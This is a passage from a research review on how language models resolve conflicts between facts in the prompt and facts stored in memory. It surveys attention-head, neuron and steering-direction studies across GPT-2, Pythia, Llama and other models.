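The stored answer, "Apple", first shows up at the word "iPhone". Much of this comes from the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. On average, the first layer's block raises the logit of the stored answer at the product's second mention from 0.9 to 1.93. The supplied answer, "Google", is strongest in the early layers at its own position. The model predicts the next word from the vector at the final "by", so both answers have to reach that position. Their logits there start below 1 and climb to around 15 by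 the last layer. The supplied answer starts to lead after the fifth layer, and the attention blocks contribute more to its lead than the feed-forward blocks do.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced how the supplied and stored answers reach the last position of a prompt. One of their prompts states that the capital of France is Rome and then asks for the capital of France. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, they stopped the last position from attending to one part of the prompt, over nine neighbouring layers at a time, and measured the effect on the model's answer. In the early and middle layers, the answer depended on the words of the question, first the relation ("capital") and then the subject ("France"). Information about the answers themselves reached the last position in later layers. When the model had answered "Paris", blocking attention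 to "Rome" made "Paris" more probable, and blocking attention to "France" in the false sentence made it less probable. So the last position gets the supplied answer from "Rome" and the stored one mostly from "France".

The stored answer does not always take that route. When Jin and colleagues put a true sentence in front of the false one, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, and the last position took "Paris" from the prompt instead of from "France". A model can copy a fact that it is also able to recall, so a correct answer alone does not show whether the model copied or recalled it.

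### What one head adds to each answer

Each head writes a vector into the residual stream at the last position. The final step multiplies the residual stream by a separate vector for each word in the vocabulary. Because the residual stream is a sum of everything the layers have written, researchers can work out one head's share of any logit, apart from a rescaling at the end. With **h** for the head's output and **u** for a word's vector, the head's contribution to the contest is

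Δ = **h**·**u**(Google) − **h**·**u**(Apple)

A positive Δ means that the head favours the supplied answer. Take three invented heads:

| Head | Adds to "Apple" | Adds to "Google" | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.5 | +1.3 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

Suppose the rest of the model gives a logit of 10 to both "Google" and "Apple" and 9.5 to "Microsoft", which none of the three heads affects. With head A alone, "Google" leads "Apple" by 1.3 and is e^1.3, or about 3.7, times as probable. Adding either B or C cuts the lead to 0.5 and the ratio to about 1.6, so they are equally good memory heads as measured by Δ. But B raises the logit of "Apple", while C only lowers that of "Google". As a result, if these three words are the only candidates, the probability of "Microsoft" is 7% with A and B and 17% with A and C.

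Δ also leaves out a head's effects through later layers, and Ortu and colleagues warn that the logit lens can mislead, especially early in the network. Researchers therefore check candidate heads by setting their output to zero, or multiplying it by a factor α, and seeing whether the answers change.

Path patching is a more careful version of the same check. Jin and colleagues recorded every head's output on the France prompt, then again with a meaningless placeholder in place of "Rome". They then reran the original prompt, replacing one head's output with its output from the placeholder run and holding every other head at its original output. If the swap changes the probabilities of "Rome" and "Paris" from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.1, the gap between them grows from 0.3 to 0.7. The head's score is the original gap minus the new one, 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the minus sign means that the head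 had been reducing the model's preference for "Rome". Holding the other heads fixed prevents the swap from changing their outputs and so affecting the score.

### Turning heads up, down and off

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) started this line of work in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They used 62,992 prompts, each containing a false statement of a country's capital, such as London for Poland, followed by a question about the capital. They measured Δ for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b on 200 of the prompts, half of which the model had answered from memory and half from the context. From the heads that consistently pushed the model toward either the memorized or the supplied answer, they picked one memory head (head 7 in layer 15) and one context head, and the multiplier α that worked best for each.

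The best multiplier for the memory head was −0.7, which made the head subtract 70% of what it normally adds. On the 100 trial prompts that the model had answered from memory, this changed more than 80% of the predictions to the supplied answer. Over the full set, supplied answers rose from 26% to 86.2% and stored answers fell from 43% to 4%. Before the intervention, the model had given the stored answer more often for countries that are common in its training data. The intervention removed this pattern.

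Getting the model to give the stored answer more often was much harder. Turning up the memory head raised the share of stored answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention alone may not be enough, because the feed-forward blocks hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

They also broke the matrix that governs the memory head's output into its strongest components and listed the words that each one promotes. Many of the words were geographical, so they conclude that the head carries knowledge of geography and is not a general "truthfulness" component. Using the same multiplier on this head failed on CounterFact, which covers companies, people and dates as well as places. The model gave the stored answer and the supplied answer less often there, and something else more often. The geographical interpretation is somewhat uncertain, because another memory head that they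 tried gave similar results but its components had no such clear theme.

Jin and colleagues removed groups of heads, rather than changing a single head as Yu and colleagues did. They first ranked the heads of GPT-2 XL by how sensitive the model's prediction of each answer was to them. The top 5% for the stored answer were the memory heads, and the top 5% for the supplied answer were the context heads. When the heads' outputs were projected onto the vocabulary, those of the memory heads pointed to the stored answer much more often than those of the context heads did, and the reverse held for the supplied answer. This is direct evidence that some heads behave like the invented head B.

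They then used path patching to find the heads that worked against the desired answer, and set those heads to zero. Averaged over eight models, removing the heads that worked against memory raised the share of stored answers about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing those that worked against the context raised the share of supplied answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. The newest commercial models obey an instruction to answer from memory, but the same instruction cut GPT-2 XL's stored answers from 59.2% to 12.5%, so that model needed the heads removed.

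Jin and colleagues call their heads universal because heads chosen on capitals also worked for questions about official languages, countries and continents. Their figures support this only in part. In GPT-2 XL, removing the heads raised the share of stored answers from 59.2% to 97.9% on capitals but only from 37.2% to 50.9% on countries. All these subjects are also geographical, so the test would not have exposed a head like the one Yu and colleagues found. Jin and colleagues say that the heads may have other functions and that their study did not explore how removing them affects the model's other abilities.

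### Heads that suppress a copy

In GPT-2 small, Ortu and colleagues found four heads in layers 9 and 10 that push strongly towards the supplied word. Two others, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10) and L11H10, are like the invented head C and account for about 70% of all the push in the opposite direction. They attend mainly to "Google", as the copying heads do, whereas heads recalling that Apple makes the iPhone should attend to "iPhone". They add less than the average head in their layers to the logit of "Apple", and they lower the logit of "Google" by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other heads in the network.

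Interventions confirmed that the two heads matter. Removing both cut GPT-2's rate of stored answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two heads' attention to the supplied word by five, the rate rose from 4% to about 50%. More attention from these heads to the supplied word makes the model less likely to output it. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the rate of stored answers from 30% to about 50%.

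A head might lower the logit of "Google" because the word is false, which would require some access to what is true. Or it might lower the logit of any word the model is about to copy, which requires no knowledge of the world. Callum McDougall and colleagues had already argued for the second explanation in the case of L10H7. In their account, when earlier layers predict a word that already occurs in the prompt, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's logit. They called this copy suppression, and it can be useful in a model that tends to repeat itself. The prompts of Ortu and colleagues can't be used to tell the two explanations apart, because the word available to copy is always false.

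In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, a reproduction of this work, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) put a true sentence in the prompt instead of a false one. "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by" should end in "Apple", and if the heads act only against falsehoods, strengthening their attention should not change that. But the heads suppressed true words too. In GPT-2, the share of correct answers fell below 90% when they multiplied the attention by five, and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at ten, and its usual replacements were "the" and "also".

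At a multiplier of five, the false word was weakened far more than the true one. This doesn't necessarily show selectivity, because both copying and recall support a true word, so the same intervention should weaken it less. Large multipliers also distort a model, since attention weights normally sum to one. To check whether this distortion explained the effect, Campregher and colleagues turned up random heads in the same layers of GPT-2. At multipliers up to ten, the model mostly kept giving the supplied answer, so the effect comes from the specific heads under study and not from changing attention in general.

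If the heads only suppress "Google", something else must supply "Apple". Campregher and colleagues noticed that in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts the true answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Apple A5 is developed by". With the attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of those prompts and 23% of the rest. On 45% of the rest it gave neither the true nor the supplied answer, the same shift to third candidates that "Microsoft" illustrates in the invented example. Much of what looked like recall was therefore copying from the subject's name. Pythia-6.9B did somewhat better on prompts without such a hint, where increasing the attention raised true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

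The reproduction also varied the wording around the false sentence. Campregher and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with phrases such as "Repeat", "Updated fact", "This is true" and "Pretend the following is true". In GPT-2, each important head kept favouring the same answer, supplied or stored, under every wording, with small changes in strength. A competent reader asked what is really true would treat an updated fact differently from a pretence. The heads' behaviour does not reflect that difference, as one would expect of components that react only to a repeated word.

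The form of the sentence mattered more. When the false statement read "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." and the unfinished sentence kept its original form, GPT-2 gave the stored answer 2,186 times in 10,000 without any intervention, compared with 412 times when the two sentences had the same form. So part of the 96% reported earlier comes from the model completing a pattern it has just seen. This is called induction: after "A B … A", the model predicts "B".

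### Copying without a premise

Copying does not even require the pattern. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts whose context was irrelevant to the question, such as "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" followed by an unfinished sentence about the capital of Nigeria. The model raised the logit of every word from the context. Placing a random word, "Promotion", before a question about the colour of mangoes also made that word more probable. Niu and colleagues call this contextual entrainment.

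Next they searched for heads to switch off. Because heads interact, they gave every head an on-off switch and trained all the switches together, rather than ranking heads one by one. The training aimed to reduce the effect while turning off as few heads as possible. For capitals, the search selected 36 of the model's 1,024 heads. A misleading context had raised the average logit of the distracting word from 8.75 to 12.99. With the 36 heads off, it rose only from 7.87 to 8.01, and the right answer ranked first throughout. Switching off the heads did little harm to other abilities, such as arithmetic and translation.

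A head can raise the logit of "Google" simply because the word is in the prompt, whether or not the prompt asserts anything about Google. This weakens the idea of a context head, just as copy suppression weakens the idea of a memory head. However, false statements raised the logits of their words more than true statements did, so the effect depends partly on what the model knows. Niu and colleagues leave open where this dependence comes from.

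### Heads that change sides

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tests whether an attention head favors the same answer, supplied or stored, in different contexts. Its benchmark, ParaConflict, presents each fact with no conflict, with a single false sentence, or with a coherent passage that argues for the false answer. Using the questions about capitals, Li, Chen and Tong removed heads one at a time from Gemma, a small Google model. The table lists the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the supplied answer after a single false sentence, and gives the change in each answer's probability.

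| Removed head | One false sentence: supplied | One false sentence: stored | Passage: supplied | Passage: stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

After a single false sentence, all four heads suppressed the supplied answer, as memory heads do. After a passage, the last two promoted it. Four heads in one model are a small sample, and effects picked for their size tend to shrink towards zero on new data, but these two went well past zero and changed sign.

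Whole blocks were just as inconsistent. Li and colleagues removed the attention block, the feed-forward block or both in each of 26 layers. Nearly every removal made the stored answer less probable on questions without conflict, but more probable after a passage. Only six attention blocks and one feed-forward block raised the stored answer's probability in all three situations, and no whole layer did. This may be partly because the stored answer had a probability of only about 0.03 after a persuasive passage, so it had almost no room to fall, and nearly any damage to the copying mechanism could only raise it.

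The effects of removing heads were not additive either. After a passage, removing the best head raised the probability of the stored answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24. Removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14, although each of the ten had helped when Li and colleagues removed it alone.

They explain this with a model small enough to analyse by hand, which has two layers with one head each. In the recall task, the model is given a subject and must produce the matching answer. In the induction task, it must produce the word that followed the query word earlier in the text. The first head marks each position with the word that came before it. The second head attends to the position marked as following the query word and copies the word there. It also attends to the subject and writes the stored answer for it. The second head therefore does both tasks,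 and a prompt whose supplied answer conflicts with the stored one triggers both at once.

Let C₁ be the strength of the second head's attention to the word it can copy, and C₂ the strength of its attention to the subject. Let C₃ and C₄ be how strongly it writes the copied word and the stored answer. The model gives the stored answer if

exp(C₁)·C₃ < exp(C₂)·C₄

and the supplied one otherwise. With C₁ = 2, C₂ = 1, C₃ = 1 and C₄ = 2, the two sides are about 7.4 and 5.4, and copying wins. If training had made the written answer a little stronger, with C₄ = 3, the right side would be about 8.2 and recall would win. The same head would then look like a memory head, although it works exactly as before. In a simplified setting, Li and colleagues prove that ordinary training produces a head of this double kind, so it is not a contrived case.

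The toy model also shows why the effects of removing heads can cancel out. In a prompt where the model copies the supplied answer, removing either head makes that answer less likely, so both look like context heads. But once the first head is removed, the second can no longer find the word to copy, so it attends to the subject and produces the stored answer. Someone who removes both heads on that basis also removes the recall they wanted.

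Li and colleagues built a method around this point called JuICE ("Just Run Twice"). On the first run, the model processes the prompt without intervention while they save the outputs of a few chosen heads. On the second, they add or subtract scaled copies of those outputs. In the toy model, this subtracts the second head's copying from the first run and leaves its recall on the second run in place. They choose only heads whose effect never goes the wrong way in any type of conflict, and four examples about capitals are enough to choose them. Averaged over six kinds of fact, JuICE raised the rate at which Gemma gave its stored answer after a persuasive passage from 0.2% to 73.4%. The removal method of Jin and colleagues reached 42.4%, and a one-run version of JuICE reached 52.7%.

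Which answer a head favours can also depend on the subject of the question. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found a head (L24H5) that favours the supplied answer when the answer is a place and the stored answer when it is a language. Its average Δ over the whole dataset is 0.03, so a search based on averages would miss it, even though it has a strong effect on individual prompts. In GPT-2, the strongest heads varied in strength between categories, but each favoured the same answer throughout. Campregher and colleagues suspect that heads specialise more as models grow, but they compared only two models, which differ in design, and they say that testing this would require a proper series of model sizes.

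Niu and colleagues found further evidence with a different method. Their search turned off 30 heads for questions about a country's language and 110 for questions about which company makes a product, and the two sets only partly overlapped. They argue that a fixed list of memory heads and context heads for a whole model cannot explain this. The search would exaggerate the differences if several sets of heads could do the same job and it happened to find one of them. But repeated searches found much the same heads, so chance is probably not the main reason for the differences.

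### Entropy neurons

Researchers have credited some neurons, as well as attention heads, with holding back copying. Each feed-forward block has thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. A few neurons in the last layer, known as entropy neurons, write almost entirely in directions that the final conversion to logits ignores. The rescaling before that conversion depends on the length of the whole vector, so extra length in an ignored direction shrinks all the logits together. This changes how evenly the probabilities are spread but hardly changes which word ranks first.

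Earlier work had linked entropy neurons to the heads that carry out induction. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, therefore tested whether these neurons help decide which answer a model gives when the prompt contradicts what it has stored. Their prompts repeat a false sentence, as in "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". They studied five models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B, in which entropy neurons made up at most 0.2% of the last layer's neurons. Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, had twelve. They fixed each entropy neuron at its average activity and counted how many answers changed from stored to supplied, from supplied to stored, or to or from something else. They did the same with 100 random sets of other neurons for comparison.

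In Phi-1.5, switching off the entropy neurons had a larger effect than 99% of the random sets of neurons did, but it changed the source of only 1% of the answers. Among answers that had been neither stored nor supplied, 2.5% became the supplied word, compared with 0.3% when random neurons were switched off. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that the entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context.

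The effect in actual conflicts is weaker than that conclusion suggests. If entropy neurons protect stored answers, switching them off should turn stored answers into supplied ones. That happened to 0.4% of stored answers in Phi-1.5, against 0.2% for random neurons, and to 2.2% in Mistral-7B, against 0.6%. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B it happened less often than with random neurons. The entropy neurons seem to affect whether a model falls back on copying when it has no firm answer of its own. The result also depends on the level at which the neurons are fixed. When Tighidet and colleagues fixed those of Llama-3-8B well above their average activity instead of at it, 99.5% of the answers changed source, which probably reflects damage to the model more than its normal working.

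### What remains of a fixed division of labour

The best-supported finding is how the two answers move through the network. Experiments on several models consistently show that the stored answer forms at the subject, the supplied answer is held at the position of its own word, and attention in the later layers brings both to the last position. Individual heads also have consistent roles, within limits. In GPT-2, L10H7 and L11H10 oppose the supplied word under every introductory phrase that Campregher and colleagues tried, and JuICE works because some heads push in the same direction in every type of conflict that Li and colleagues built.

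A head's role does not carry over reliably to a new subject, a longer context or another model. The names also cover more than one mechanism. A "memory head" favours the stored answer over the supplied one, which it can do either by recalling "Apple" or by suppressing "Google". Path patching with a placeholder may even be biased towards finding suppressors. A head that reads "Paris" off "France" should write much the same thing whether the false sentence names Rome or a placeholder, so swapping its output changes little and its score stays near zero. A head that lowers "Rome" stops doing so when a placeholder replaces the word, so its score is large. Reporting each head's contributions to the two answers separately, instead of only their difference, and repeating the test with a true sentence in the prompt would distinguish the two kinds of head.

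A multiplier tuned for one head on a short prompt could easily be wrong for a longer one, which is another reason to distrust it. Fouilhé and colleagues put about 128 tokens of prose on plant cells between the false sentence and the question, and measured answers without intervening on heads. The added text raised the share of supplied answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8b, but lowered it in some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, by as much as 28 and 39 percentage points respectively. Later work has looked for a steadier control in a single direction of the residual stream, which many heads can write to at once.

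None of these experiments required a model to represent whether a statement is true. Copying makes a word more likely because it is in the prompt, suppression makes it less likely for the same reason, and recall makes words usually associated with the subject more likely. Together they can produce "Apple" or "Google" without any component representing that one is true in the world and the other only in context.

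## A single direction that sets whether the model follows the context or its memory

A model could record whether to follow the context or its memory as a single value in the residual stream, which many heads help to set and later heads read. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for such a value in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They tell the model whether to give the supplied or the stored answer, so either answer can be correct for the same premise and question. Most earlier experiments left that choice to the model.

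The task is called controllable context sensitivity. Its abbreviation, CCS, also stands for contrast-consistent search, an unrelated method that finds a truth direction without labels.

### One question under two instructions

Each prompt contains a context ("The capital of France is London"), an instruction and a question. The instruction is either "Only consider the context in answering the query" or "Ignore the context in answering the query". The first makes London the right answer and the second makes it Paris. Minder and colleagues score a model by pair accuracy, which gives credit for an item only if the model answers correctly under both instructions. Over N items,

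PairAcc = (1/N) · Σ [answer under "only consider" = supplied answer] · [answer under "ignore" = stored answer]

Each bracket is 1 if the equality holds and 0 if it fails. A model that answers "London" and then "Paris" gets 1 · 1 = 1 for the item. A model that ignores the instruction and always copies from the context answers "London" both times and gets 1 · 0 = 0. Over a whole dataset, that model would answer half of the prompts correctly but have a pair accuracy of zero. A model that got each version right 90% of the time, independently, would have a pair accuracy of 81%.

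The contexts are mostly paragraphs generated by a language model to support a false answer. In one, the Finnish-born Pasi Rautiainen is an honorary citizen of Tunisia, and the question is about his citizenship. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-following versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and Gemma-2 9B on 2,048 such examples, and the models reached pair accuracies of 85 to 95%. Llama did almost as well without fine-tuning, at about 88%, when the prompt began with ten worked examples. On questions that needed an extra step of reasoning, the fine-tuned Llama lost a little accuracy, and the Llama prompted with worked examples lost much more. Both did far worse on arithmetic, where the context might state that 5 = 9, so that (5 + 1)/2 becomes 5.

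### Where the instruction takes effect

To do the task, a model has to retrieve the stored answer, read the supplied one and select which one to output. Minder and colleagues looked for each step by patching between two prompts that differ in one way.

| What they wanted to locate | Activations come from | Activations go into | A successful patch changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | "Ignore the context", capital of France | "Only listen to the context", capital of France | London to Paris |
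| The stored answer | "Ignore the context", capital of France | "Ignore the context", capital of Italy | Rome to Paris |
| The supplied answer | "Only listen", context names London | "Only listen", context names Rome | Rome to London |

They also ran the first test in the opposite direction. In every case they replaced only the outputs of attention blocks at the last position, because attention delivers information for the answer there. As a check, they patched the feed-forward blocks of all layers at that position, which raised the probability of the desired stored answer to at most 54%, compared with 86% from patching the attention blocks of seven layers.

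Llama's 32 layers give over four billion possible sets of layers to patch, so Minder and colleagues build one set step by step. They patch from the bottom layer upwards until the answer from the first run reaches a probability of 0.88 at some layer of the second run. They then drop layers from the bottom while the answer stays that probable. If later layers still suppress the answer, they patch those too, until the answer leads its rival by 0.3 at the output. They measure an answer's probability partway through the network by having the model translate the intermediate vector into words.

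In the fine-tuned Llama, patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to change the answer from "London" to "Paris" or the reverse. These layers probably bring in the instruction rather than the answer itself, and later layers then retrieve the matching answer. When the patch switched the model to the context, the supplied answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. The stored answer arrives at the last position mainly between layers 13 and 18, and the supplied answer mainly between 24 and 28. Neither answer got through unless layer 24 was in the patched set, so Minder and colleagues suspect that this layer loads one or the other according to the instruction.

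### One dimension in layer 16

An instruction to use one source or the other is a binary variable, which a single number can hold. Minder and colleagues looked for that number after layer 16, the last layer in the range they had found. They wanted a vector **u** of length 1 such that exchanging only the part of the activation along **u** would exchange the instruction. With **h**₁ for the activation in the run that supplies the value and **h**₂ for the one that receives it, the patched activation is

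**h** = **h**₂ − (**u**·**h**₂)**u** + (**u**·**h**₁)**u**

Suppose activations had only two entries and **u** were (1, 0). If the activation is (−4, 2) in the "ignore" run and (5, 3) in the "only listen" run, patching the first into the second along **u** gives (−4, 3). Minder and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and trained **u** to make the first run's answer as probable as possible in the patched second run.

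They then deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the value along **u** in one layer, using 6 to make the model follow the context and −6 to make it follow its memory. This gave the fine-tuned Llama a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when the prompt contained the instruction.

The same **u** works in models that never had the fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning did not create the switch. In the ordinary instruction-following Llama, it gave a pair accuracy of 73% with no examples of the task, far above what that model achieved with written instructions. The base model, which has had no training to follow instructions, scored 0% without examples, but with steering and ten worked examples it beat even the steered fine-tuned model. The direction did little in a base model that had been fine-tuned on the task, perhaps because its weights had moved furthest from those of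 the model in which **u** was learned. Mistral and Gemma each have their own direction, which carried over in a similar way.

Without intervention, the average values along **u** under the two instructions were further apart in versions of Llama with higher pair accuracy (correlation 0.908). This suggests that the models normally use this direction to follow the instruction, although a correlation cannot prove that.

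### A direction from facts alone

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a steering direction without using any instruction. They ran each question alone and after a passage with a false answer, and kept the questions that the model answered correctly alone but wrongly after the passage. Their direction is the difference between the average activations at the end of the two prompts, taken from the layer where the angle between the two averages is largest (layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B). Adding a multiple of it makes the model favour answers from memory, and subtracting it makes the model favour answers from the context.

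Lou and colleagues found the direction using one dataset, NQ-Swap, in which the true answer in each passage is replaced with another name. They then applied it unchanged to four other datasets. The table gives the percentage of Llama's answers that matched the desired source, context or memory, before and after steering.

| Dataset | Towards memory: before | after | Towards context: before | after |
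|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 33.7 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 55.5 |
| ParaConflict | 15.8 | 83.9 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| MacNoise | 46.2 | 60.0 | 27.0 | 34.1 |
| MemoTrap | 66.7 | 75.4 | 30.0 | 53.3 |
| CounterFact | 35.7 | 38.9 | 60.0 | 60.7 |

There is some transfer, but it is very uneven, with almost none on CounterFact. On NQ-Swap, Minder and colleagues' direction, which Lou and colleagues included for comparison, raised the share of answers Llama gave from memory to 53.5%, nearly as high as the new direction did.

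The new direction may not be specific to conflict, because the two prompts behind it differ in whether there is a passage at all. Lou and colleagues checked this by building other directions from passages that were irrelevant to the question. On ParaConflict, steering towards memory raised stored answers from 15.9% to 86.5% with the original kind of direction, and to 74.0% with the kind built from irrelevant passages. Across the four datasets tested, the irrelevant passages produced between about half and four fifths of the gain. Much of the direction's effect therefore seems to come from changing how far the model uses the text in its prompt, whether or not that text contradicts anything. Where no passage contradicted the answer, steering towards memory also made the model lose between 2% and 19% of its previously correct answers, depending on the dataset.

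Steering along the same direction improved some tasks that involve more than a conflict between two facts. When retrieved documents contained deliberately false answers and the task was to follow them, Llama's score rose from 62% to 82%. On a test of obeying formatting rules, it rose only from 33.6% to 35.0%. According to an appendix, the corrected answers in these tasks came from positive steering, but the paper defines positive steering as pushing towards memory, so it is hard to tell what the direction was doing there.

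### Whether the unedited model uses the direction

Steering can change an answer by pushing a model into a state it would never reach by itself. To avoid this, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, exchanged only values that occur naturally. They varied how much authority the prompt gave a false claim, as in "The grass is definitely purple" and "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". Qwen2.5-7B gave the supplied answer 90% of the time after the first kind of wording and 14% after the second. They found the authority direction using prompts in which the claim was true, so that only the wording differed. They then swapped the values along that direction between the two versions of each false claim, at eight layers in turn.

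The swaps changed the answers by 68% of the gap between the two wordings in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, counting the changes in both versions together. If each version had fully taken on the other's behaviour, the total would have been 200%, so on average a swap moved the answers about a third of the way in Qwen and about 15% of the way in OLMo. Swaps along random directions did almost nothing. The models do use the direction, but most of the effect of authority does not depend on it.

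The direction also carried over poorly to a different kind of question. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned on colours closed 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for one learned on materials. On colour questions, the material direction closed 21% and the colour direction 74%. With facts about US states and countries, a direction learned on one set separated claims in the other by authority almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 0.995), but swapping values along it at any single layer changed the rate of supplied answers by less than four percentage points. Single-layer swaps have weak effects in general, so swapping at several layers might do more.

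Transfer was probably wider in Lou and colleagues' experiments because their intervention was larger. They added up to three times the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. An intervention that large can change the answer even if its direction only partly overlaps with the one the model uses, whereas swapping natural values needs a much closer match. A steering direction that works everywhere is therefore weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems.

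### One dimension or two

The sources do not always compete. A passage and the model's memory may support the same answer, or each may hold half of what the question needs. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, argue that a single direction cannot represent such cases. Suppose that an activation contains an amount c of context knowledge along one direction and an amount p of stored knowledge along another, at right angles to it. A reading along a single direction **v** is then

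r = a·c + b·p

where a and b measure how far **v** points along each of the two. One equation with two unknowns has infinitely many solutions. With a = 1 and b = −1, for example, c = 3 and p = 1 give a reading of 2, but so do c = 12 and p = 10. In the first case the model draws a little on the context and hardly at all on memory, and in the second it draws heavily on both.

On four sets of questions, Islam and colleagues sorted answers by whether the context and the model's memory agreed, complemented each other or conflicted, and measured each answer's value along a single direction. The values for the three groups overlapped, with averages near zero. The researchers then trained two directions, using a third instruction, "Consider the context", which lets the model use both sources. Setting the values along these two directions reproduced the model's answer under the corresponding instruction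 in 83 to 96% of cases. On a set of tasks with supplied documents, it also reduced the number of responses with unsupported claims from 243 to 193 out of 450.

The algebra is correct, but it does not count against what Minder and colleagues found. Their direction distinguishes two instructions about rival answers. When the context and the model's memory agree, there are no rival answers, so we would expect the values to overlap near zero. The data also do not establish that the second dimension measures a contribution from memory. Islam and colleagues show that two dimensions account for nearly all the variation in the activation at the answer word, but that activation holds much besides the balance between context and memory. The training also forces the two directions to be at right angles.

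Shih and colleagues found that in Qwen, adding a second dimension to the authority direction roughly doubled the average effect of a swap, from 33% to 69% of the gap on new colour questions. But when they shuffled the labels for high and low authority and rebuilt the two dimensions, the result was at least as good in all 99 attempts. Extra dimensions may give more control because they carry more of the activation across. One dimension gives substantial control over which of two rival answers the model chooses. Measuring how much each source contributed requires at least two, and researchers still have to show that a given pair measures this.

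### Choosing a source and judging truth

A direction that switches the model from context to memory can make its answer false, because the context may be right and the memory out of date, as with the restaurant that moved. When it switches "London" to "Paris", though, it looks rather like a direction that switches false to true.

| Premise in the prompt | Instruction | Source the model uses | Is the answer true in the world? |
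|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in Italy" (false) | Only consider the context | Context | No |
| "Paris is in Italy" (false) | Ignore the context | Memory | Yes |
| "The restaurant moved last week" (true) | Only consider the context | Context | Yes |
| "The restaurant moved last week" (true) | Ignore the context | Memory | No |

A source direction varies with the third column, and a truth direction varies with the last. Minder and colleagues and Lou and colleagues tested only cases like the first two rows, where the context supports a false answer and the stored answer is true. Their experiments therefore can't distinguish a direction that encodes "use memory" from one that encodes "answer truthfully".

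Other evidence favours the first reading. Shih and colleagues learned their direction from claims that were true under both wordings, so it cannot have come from a difference in truth. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) tests this more directly, using prompts with two documents that support different answers. A direction in Qwen predicted which document the model would answer from, with an AUROC of 0.994 on new examples. It still did so when the documents were swapped, and it tracked the document the model used rather than the truthful one. The signal was clear only around the answer and much weaker at the end of the prompt, which suggests that the source is determined late.

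The source direction and truth directions also act on different things. Minder and colleagues set the value of the source direction at the end of a question, before there is any statement to be true or false. Steering along a truth direction changes the verdict on an existing statement. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), it switched the yes-or-no labels of every model except Qwen in almost all cases, with or without added context. A model told to use only the context could therefore answer "London" while its activations still marked that answer as false in the world, and the source direction cannot show whether this happens.

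### Stories and suppositions in place of instructions

Minder and colleagues always tell the model explicitly whether to follow the context or its memory, either in a verbal instruction or as a number ("Context weight: 0"). Models trained only on the verbal instruction had trouble interpreting even the number. A novelist who asks "In my book, which country is Paris in?" gives no such instruction, so the model has to infer the source from the fictional frame. Lou and colleagues did not test fiction or supposition either. The rumours used by Shih and colleagues are closer to such a frame, but a rumour is still a claim about the real world, and its wording only affects how far to trust it.

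Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, did vary the frame. A typical prompt reads "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." Other versions put the second colour in a belief, a film, a dream, the past or a hypothetical ("If things were different, the cup would be green"). They trained a small set of dimensions, much as Minder and colleagues trained **u**, to control which of the two colours a model gives under one kind of frame. They then applied the same dimensions, unchanged, to the other kinds.

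In Qwen2.5-3B, a set trained on one frame also switched the colour under another in 81 to 85% of cases, compared with 28 to 38% for a random set of the same size. Steele and colleagues scored this transfer on a scale where 0 is the random result and 1 is the control achieved within a single kind of frame. They had decided in advance that 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. Qwen scored 0.73, Falcon3-3B 0.71 and Pythia-2.8b 0.89, so all three passed, two of them narrowly. Sets trained on paintings transferred least well. The transfer also required about four dimensions in Qwen and Pythia. Directions computed as simple differences of averages, the kind Lou and colleagues use, steered no better than random ones.

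This is good evidence that models handle several frames in a similar way. But the prompt contains both colours, so the model chooses between them and never has to set aside something it learned in training. The result doesn't show whether the dimensions that separate the painting from reality include the one that separates context from memory.

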